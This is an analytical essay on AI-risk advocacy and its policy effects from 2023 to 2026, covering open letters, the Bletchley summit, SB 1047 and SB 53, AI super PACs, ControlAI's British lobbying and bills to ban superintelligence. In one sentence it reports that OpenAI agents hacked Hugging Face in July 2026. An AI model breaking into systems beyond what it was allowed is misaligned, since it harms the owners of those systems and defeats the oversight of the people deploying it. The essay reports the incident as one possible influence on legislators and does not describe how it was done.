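Votes are a stronger sign than survey answers that people care about an issue. In the November 2026 midterm elections, about 45 local ballot measures concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. About 33 measures to restrict data centres passed, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), which takes the numbers from tracking cited by the technology site Tom's Hardware. The figures are approximate and second-hand, but a small error in the count would not change the finding that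 restrictions passed in many places.

Landes writes that the main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Ballots don't record voters' reasons, so some people may have voted for restrictions because they fear superintelligence, but the Ipsos poll suggests that this wasn't the usual motive. About two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities. Someone who fears extinction has little reason to care where a data centre is, because a superintelligence would be equally dangerous anywhere, whereas noise and pressure on local services depend heavily on location.

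These votes show that opposition to AI's physical infrastructure can win elections when the burdens are local and people can reject them directly. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory that challengers win first in places where an industry's usual allies have less control. The votes took place only where residents had a data-centre measure on the ballot, so they are not a sample of the whole country. They also do not show whether voters care more about extinction or electricity bills, since voters were not choosing between the two.

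If such restrictions slow the growth of computing power, they could help advocates of a pause. But voters who oppose a data centre in their town may be content for the company to build it elsewhere, and a council can satisfy them with cheaper electricity or quieter cooling fans.

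## Open letters, policy insiders and the campaign against them

Some advocates try to persuade a few ministers, legislators or officials instead of the public. Researchers can't run an experiment on a single government decision, but they can use process tracing, which tests a causal claim by checking whether each step it implies left the evidence it should have. For example, if an open letter changed a government's plans, the change should have come after the letter, and there should be signs that officials read it, such as borrowed wording. By these tests, the clearest success of campaigners alarmed about AI risk is a California law much weaker than the one they first asked for.

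### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, had signed when Kahn (2023) reported on the letter for Fortune, and the total later passed 31,000. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

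No laboratory announced a pause. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter and gave no sign that the letter had changed OpenAI's plans. In May, Google said that it was training Gemini, its next large model.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many experts feared extinction. Marcus signed, as The Decoder reported, although he is one of the best-known critics of language models. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed, asked them whether they worried more about unintended misbehaviour by AI or about malicious use. People with either worry could support the same pause.

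Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In Time magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The Daily Beast notes that critics accused him of proposing nuclear strikes, which he denied. He had written that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop such training, which is different from proposing to start one. A reporter quoted the article at a White House briefing within days, but no government adopted its proposal.

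Hinton made no specific demand when he left Google in May. His departure probably made the warnings more credible, because he had less to gain from them than an executive did, but it came amid so much other news that its effect is impossible to isolate.

At the end of May, signatories of the CAIS statement called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority, but they proposed no policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could therefore sign it without promising anything. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words in September 2023, as we would expect if it had influenced policymakers. However, the Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and negotiators were already working on rules for general-purpose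 systems before the statement appeared. ChatGPT's success could explain those rules even if no open letter had been published.

### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The British government changed its position more than most in 2023, and the order of events shows which part of the change the letters could have caused:

- In March, before the pause letter, ministers announced a taskforce on large AI models. In April they gave it £100 million, mainly to build national capability and encourage adoption.
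- On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement mentioned existential threats.
- On 30 May, CAIS published its statement.
- In June, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had warned that spring about a race to "God-like AI".
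- In November, Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park.

The taskforce came before the letters, so they can't have caused it, but they may have helped turn it towards safety. Hogarth's appointment is the best evidence that alarmed advocates had gained influence, since it put one of them in charge.

The company executives are an obvious rival explanation. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and Sunak's government was already referring to existential threats six days before the CAIS statement. Hassabis also signed that statement, so the executives and the campaigners overlapped. Sunak had a diplomatic motive too, because a summit gave Britain a leading role in a subject of wide interest. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) reports that he hosted the UN secretary-general and the American vice-president, and interviewed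 Musk in front of an audience.

The summit produced a declaration in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm, but it put no binding limits on developers. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models. The government that replaced Sunak's had different priorities. At a cabinet meeting in November 2024, according to the New Statesman, ministers facing budget cuts heard from Hassabis again and agreed to commit to AI. A few months later, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. As Baumgartner and Jones's theory would predict, the institute outlasted the attention that led to its creation, though with a narrower purpose.

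### Funded fellows and think tanks in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was paying for AI fellows in the American government. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings for Fortune. More than a dozen fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow came directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would immediately restrict companies.

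The arrangement is legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay such salaries, and it is common. TechCongress, another non-profit, has placed 140 technology specialists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). TechCongress's founder copied a programme that brings medical professionals to Congress.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the fellowship that drew most of the criticism. It received $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to start and $11.8 million in 2023 from another of Moskovitz's organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government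 Oversight told the Examiner that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered such charges in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. One fellow helped run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

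These replies address instructions from donors but don't fully address selection. A foundation that worries about extinction doesn't need to give orders if people who share its worries are more likely to apply. The influence can also outlast the fellowship. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and recommends Horizon, found that everyone who had completed the programme so far had stayed in policy or public service.

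The offices' later work is a better test, and it gives the critics little support. If the fellows were there to slow AI down, they failed. In May 2024, Schumer and the three senators published a plan for AI policy. Its most prominent recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence, and it proposed no licensing of powerful models.

In another case, Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, a policy that many effective altruists would like. His office did not tell the Examiner whether the fellow had played any part. But a senator who already wanted tougher controls on exports to China would be likely to choose a fellow interested in them.

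There is better evidence about the RAND Corporation, a think tank that received money from Open Philanthropy. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. President Biden then signed an order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Matheny said this before the order appeared, so he was not inventing a connection afterwards, although the head of a think tank has reason to exaggerate its importance. The order also dealt at length with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, so concern about catastrophe had not displaced these subjects. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

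### California's SB 1047

California is a clearer case because campaigners helped to write a bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the political arm of CAIS was one of its three sponsors. In California, a bill's sponsors can help draft it and organise support for it.

The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and that it could give the public false confidence because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

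Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must write, publish and follow one | Large developers must publish and follow one |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | None |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
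| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Liability | The state can sue over catastrophic harm | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

The surviving provisions mostly require companies to publish and report information, while those that could have stopped a dangerous model or made its developer pay for a disaster were dropped. The largest companies had already promised in 2024 to publish safety plans, so SB 53 made that promise a legal duty. New York's RAISE Act, which Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote, ended up close to California's law after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes.

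California might have passed a transparency law even without SB 1047, because legislators in many states were writing AI bills. But SB 53 has the same author as SB 1047, covers the same kind of developer and keeps several of its provisions. Those details are hard to explain without SB 1047. ControlAI would call SB 53 a half-measure. Under Kingdon's theory, it would count as a success for a policy entrepreneur who had a proposal ready and accepted a weaker version.

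### Marcus and the critics of present harms

In May 2023, Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee beside Altman. He asked for a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before companies release AI systems widely, and for new national and international agencies. That September, Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing, and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring AI companies to have a licence, but Congress never passed the plan.

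Even the proposal is hard to credit to Marcus, because Altman had asked for licensing at the same hearing and Blumenthal had the fellow from OpenAI in his office. The case shows that a sceptic about the technology can want stricter rules than an enthusiast, and that three possible influences on Blumenthal pointed the same way.

Critics who emphasise present harms mostly objected to the alarmed campaign's priorities. Nearly all critics of the 2023 letters complained that the letters neglected AI's current problems, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the CAIS statement "openly regulatory interference". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argues that worries about existential risk have often overshadowed the material harms of corporate AI in policy fights.

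That is the institutional version of the distraction hypothesis, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not test. Legislation gives it mixed support. In 2023, politicians and journalists paid unusual attention to extinction, and Schumer asked experts at a Senate forum for their p(doom). Yet the final EU AI Act kept its rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing, and added duties for the most powerful general models. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, a year after the letters. Both governments later delayed important parts of these laws, but because of pressure from companies and worries about competitiveness. If alarm about extinction had crowded out the older concerns, those concerns should have disappeared from the laws when attention to extinction was at its height.

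Not all of these critics dismiss long-term risks. The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch writes in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes them seriously but rejects a focus only on AI with human-level general ability.

### Andreessen, Sacks and federal policy

Opponents of regulation got more of what they wanted from the federal government than any other group of advocates. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in 2024. The Republican platform that year promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. He appointed Sacks his AI adviser, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

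Sacks had a government post and took part in making the policy, so the link between advocate and decision is much more direct than it was for the open letters. But Trump had other reasons to repeal Biden's AI order. He revoked dozens of Biden's orders on the same day, most of them unrelated to AI, and he wanted to beat China. A Republican president would quite possibly have repealed the AI order without any advice from investors.

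Andreessen and Sacks had less success in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Some members of both parties wanted to protect their states' laws, especially those about children.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed. Trump kept to his position despite this change among the industry's leaders. He rejected the idea and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

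After leaving his government post, Sacks endorsed the Innovation Council, a group that planned to spend $100 million on Republican candidates, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. The group had prepared web pages that called worries about AI's safety, energy use and effect on jobs "hoaxes", then took them offline.

### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

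Both camps tried to influence the next Congress through super PACs. AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Two networks dominated the spending on AI. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

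| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Amodei, other safety advocates and Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

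Public First argues for regulation in general and does not campaign on extinction alone. Its link with Anthropic is also looser than it appears in the table. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money would not go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

Leading the Future's 85% success rate, compared with Public First's 59%, mostly reflects its choice of races. A committee can raise its rate by giving to candidates who are sure to win. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending by late October had gone to contested general elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats.

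Leading the Future's advertising strategy early in the year was to discuss popular issues such as the economy and immigration, even if that meant leaving AI out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A victory won this way is not evidence of what voters think about AI regulation.

The most expensive fight was a June Democratic primary in a New York district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

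The attack on Bores may have been intended as a warning to other legislators. Sledge compares the AI networks with a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished candidates who supported regulation. The attack did not stop members of both parties from introducing bills in July to audit powerful AI models and to require developers to be able to shut them down. OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face that same month, which may have influenced legislators more than any fear of attack advertisements.

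The victory also led some donors to stop giving to Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would give no more. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future also lost the close general election on which it spent the most. Its Republican arm and a group that supports data centres together spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a heavily Republican state. The same night, Stan reports, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, a more lopsided result than in the count Landes cites.

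Public First supported Wiener, who will enter the House of Representatives, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's law. It transferred $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Its support for Rutinel is also evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because AI safety advocates fund the group and the Colorado law is about discrimination.

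But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Party explains much of the result. Estimating the effect of the money would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who received none, and 17 candidates are too few for a reliable comparison.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee the policies a group wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. But most new federal rules need 60 votes in the Senate, so Leading the Future can achieve much of its aim by keeping 41 senators opposed to them.

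Both camps also present themselves as more popular or independent than they are. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that Build American AI, a group linked to Leading the Future, spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to collect the names of at least 500,000 supporters. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI.

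### Alarm as advertising for AI companies

Kayser-Bril, writing for AlgorithmWatch, argues that talk of extinction is a new kind of corporate defence. While tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, he writes, AI executives draw attention to future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them. His evidence is that executives who signed the pause letter did not pause, and that von der Leyen praised voluntary rules in the same speech in which she warned of extinction, and later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

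Some of the evidence supports him. Musk signed the pause letter while he was setting up his own AI company, and a pause would have helped him catch up. An executive can also get good publicity by supporting regulation in general, and avoid its burdens by opposing each particular rule. The AI Now Institute notes that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision.

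Kayser-Bril's history is less reliable. He says American government documents from around 2016 never list societal collapse among AI's risks. But the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2016, describes a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans extinct. It concludes that such worries should have little effect on current policy. So officials knew the argument before 2023 and had decided not to act on it.

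The letter's signatories also included thousands of people with no AI company to protect, and OpenAI, the leader at the time, had the most to lose from a pause. By 2026, the theory that alarm is good for the whole industry was hard to reconcile with companies' behaviour, since OpenAI's president and investors were funding a campaign against the laws that alarm inspires. Sacks makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic spreads fear to get regulation that would burden its rivals. Alarm may well help one company and harm another, so "the industry" is too broad a category for either claim.

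Another version of the argument is that activists who wanted to slow AI have only accelerated it, as Landau-Taylor (2025) contends in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, but the connections are real. Open Philanthropy also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The counterargument is that others would have built similar companies anyway, because computing power was getting cheaper and the techniques were improving. In that case the acceleration could be only a few years, though even that would matter a great deal if Yudkowsky is right about the danger.

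### Division by party

The advocates may have helped widen the gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polling. Moskovitz has given heavily to Democrats, and Biden's officials adopted some of the safety movement's ideas, which gave Republicans a reason to distrust the advocates. Public First's associated non-profit evidently sees a problem, because it started a $15 million project to win support among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

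Politicians are less divided by party than voters. The bill to audit AI developers and the bill to require a way to shut systems down each have a Republican and a Democrat as their main authors. The senators who defended state laws came from both parties, and a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047. Both super PAC networks have a branch for each party.

The timing also makes Trump's later dismissal of the danger at least as plausible a cause as the advocates' message. If the warnings themselves had repelled conservatives, YouGov should already have found them less worried than liberals in 2023, the year of the open letters, but it did not.

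### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man and said he had been carrying a document about the threat AI poses to humanity. PauseAI condemned the attack and confirmed that the man had joined its public chat server.

Critics of the alarmed advocates argue that such violence is a predictable result of their message, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone can see attacking one of them as self-defence. The critics also point to Yudkowsky's article in Time, which mentions airstrikes. Yudkowsky replies that he was describing how governments should enforce a treaty, as they enforce other laws, and that violence by individuals would not stop AI development because other companies would continue. The experiments in "The Activist's Dilemma" suggest that extreme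 protest also reduces public support for a movement.

If prosecutors described the document correctly, it is evidence about the attacker's motive, but it doesn't show whether he would have been violent without the warnings or whether a particular advocate influenced him. The attack was very unusual, given that tens of millions of Americans tell pollsters AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. But if even one in ten million of them became violent, there would be several attackers.

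## The campaign to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States

In September 2026, a British MP and an American senator each introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, about two years after ControlAI began briefing legislators on the subject. ControlAI wrote the British bill, but its influence on the American one is much harder to establish. Neither bill has come close to becoming law.

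### From cold emails to 125 signatures

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. Its staff wrote to parliamentarians, briefed those who agreed to meet and asked them to sign a statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak in public and to raise the subject through questions, debates and amendments. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes more than 150 meetings she held for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with only their staff.

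The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept the word.

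One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask for specific actions, since they could go home well informed and still not know what to do. García Martínez now suggests specific steps earlier in the conversation. Requests like this may help explain why an organisation that set out to raise awareness began drafting legislation.

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The two writers also count over 160 meetings and report that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

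The success rate can't account for all the signatures. Even if each of 160 meetings had been with a different undecided politician, a rate of 48.5% would produce only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so politicians, more than a third of the total, must have signed some other way, such as by email or before their meeting began. García Martínez writes that supporters started introducing their colleagues, and that MPs found it easier to get involved once they saw people they trusted doing so. If some signed mainly because people they trusted had, the campaign spread partly as an availability cascade, and the number of signatures overstates how many politicians the argument persuaded.

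The rate also covers only politicians who accepted a meeting. Those who ignored the invitation were probably less interested, so briefing every politician would be unlikely to persuade half of them.

Messages from the public achieved less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Meetings produced about one signature for every two held.

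García Martínez says that the number of supporters grew slowly at first, then steadily after about ten, and faster after 40 or 50. The published totals don't show growth continuing to speed up. ControlAI passed 100 signatories in December 2025, about a year after the starting date used in the assessment, an average of roughly eight a month. The next 25 took five months, or about five a month. At the end of July 2026, Fortune (2026) still gave the total as more than 125. The most sympathetic politicians may already have signed, or ControlAI may have spent less time on signatures as it turned to legislation.

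### Comparing eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Three of these campaigns sought support from national politicians in a similar enough way to allow a comparison of speed. The monthly rate is signatures divided by months, and the next column divides that rate by the estimated number of staff who worked on Parliament.

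| Campaign | Signatures | Months | Per month | Per month per parliamentary staff member | What a signature meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 | 7.8 | 2.6 | Support for a statement requesting binding regulation |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | 66 | 3.7 | 1.9 to 3.7 | Support for a specific climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 | 7.3 | 1.5 to 2.4 | Support for a referendum on the European Union |
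| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 42 | 9.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 | A name on a motion requesting a climate law |

By this measure ControlAI was faster than Zero Hour and the People's Pledge, and used far fewer staff than the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth ran from 2005. But the ranking depends on who counts as a parliamentarian and which date is used for the start of the campaign.

ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, whereas the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories, or roughly 47, were MPs. That is 2.9 MPs a month, the same rate as Zero Hour's 192 MPs over 66 months and well below the rates for the People's Pledge and the Big Ask.

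The comparison also depends on the start date. The assessment counts from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that ControlAI began asking parliamentarians to support the statement in September. Counting from September, ControlAI gained 6.3 signatures a month over 20 months, a lower rate than the People's Pledge even with peers and devolved members included.

The signatures also required different levels of commitment. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing an Early Day Motion, which formally records an opinion but rarely leads to a debate. Zero Hour's supporters backed a bill whose details opponents could criticise. The assessment rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment, presumably because of the word "extinction". But the statement doesn't mention a ban, and it asks the government to do something it had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing party policy.

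The other five campaigns are even less comparable. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign got 1,152 local councillors to sign an online pledge in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts the members of parliamentary groups it has worked with over forty years. The Conservative Environment Network asks MPs only to agree with broad principles, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a group of MPs who opposed climate policies.

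The best argument for ControlAI is that it started with a less familiar issue than the People's Pledge did. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already supported a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. When ControlAI began, according to the assessment, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI. But the issue was not entirely new at Westminster, because Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit a year earlier and its previous prime minister had spoken publicly about existential threats from AI.

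The assessment was not independent. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. Much of the data came from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. The writers disclose all this and invite criticism, but they chose the comparison campaigns and conclude that ControlAI deserves more money. A less sympathetic assessor could have concluded from the same data that ControlAI recruited MPs at an ordinary speed with a small team.

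Speed is also a poor measure of success. The government announced a climate change bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and Parliament passed it two years later. About 18 months into its own campaign, ControlAI had an amendment that the Commons had not yet considered.

### The industry's access to ministers

AI companies had far more contact with the people who decide government policy. In official disclosures covering October 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and other pro-AI organisations, and about one with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, compared with 28 for all non-industry organisations combined.

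The 530 meetings can't fairly be compared with ControlAI's 160, since the companies met ministers and ControlAI mostly met backbenchers. The total also leaves out meetings with advisers and other informal contact, so it understates the industry's access. But some of the meetings may have been about a new data centre or software for hospitals, and the total doesn't show how many covered safety rules.

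According to Baumgartner and Jones's theory, campaigners who lack influence in the main institution should look for another one. ControlAI went to backbenchers and peers, who can start debates and propose laws but can't make the government support them. Backbenchers became more supportive of ControlAI's position while the government stayed unmoved, as we would expect if access to ministers matters. However, a government that wanted investment in AI would also have met many companies and opposed a ban, even if the meetings changed nobody's mind.

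### From regulation to prohibition

The British campaign first called for regulation, and calls for a ban became prominent later. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a prohibition in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. García Martínez reports that in December British MPs called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles.

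FLI's statement and ControlAI's briefings could each have prompted those calls. García Martínez writes that ControlAI moved on to arguing for a prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, but she doesn't say exactly when. An MP who attended a briefing in the spring and then read about the FLI statement in the autumn might not know which had influenced them more.

The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. In the first, on 8 January, one peer asked the government to recognise that superintelligence could cause extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to seek an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The last two requests are the main parts of the bill that ControlAI later drafted. In the second debate, on 29 January, a speaker described an emerging coalition of experts, industry leaders, citizens and "organisations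 such as ControlAI" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

With ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel then drafted an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. A cross-party group of MPs tabled it on 18 March as NC12. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. It would also have required a report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

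The clearest sign of ControlAI's influence is the definition of superintelligence in NC12. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a system counts as superintelligent under NC12 if it can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, used exactly these words in an interview with California Insider in December 2025, three months before MPs tabled the amendment.

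TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar shutdown powers in the House of Lords in September. The government rejected the proposal. ControlAI lists Clement-Jones as a supporter.

### The two bills

ControlAI wrote the British bill. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that it drafted the text with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and that lawmakers who supported its campaign would introduce it. Before that, ControlAI had presented a full draft bill to the prime minister's office and invited parliamentarians to adopt it. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) also name ControlAI as the bill's author.

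ControlAI's part in the American bill was smaller. *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*, from the Turkish news site Mynet, reports that the organisation advised on it. Miotti says only that ControlAI shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties, and that the draft would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would also pause advanced AI, so it can't simply be a copy of ControlAI's draft. Their published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, credits no outside organisation.

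The British details in the table come from ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The American details come mainly from Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' press release, and from The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

| | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
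|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Alex Sobel (Labour) | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) |
| Introduced in 2026 | 8 September | S. 5493 on 23 September, H.R. 10538 on 24 September |
| Superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or is able to destroy or disempower humanity |
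| Other restrictions | Monitoring of computing power, limits on dangerous skills, a ban on automated AI research | A pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has safety rules in place |
| Maximum penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines | A "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve |
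| Other countries | Ministers must seek a worldwide ban | American policy would be to seek agreements and use measures such as export controls |

The British bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state. Nobody could safely test whether a system can overpower the army, so in practice the bill would mostly restrict what it calls precursors. These include breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Anyone who deliberately made an AI system materially better at one of these could face the same penalties as someone who built a superintelligence. A company that trains AI to find weaknesses in its clients' networks might well break this law.

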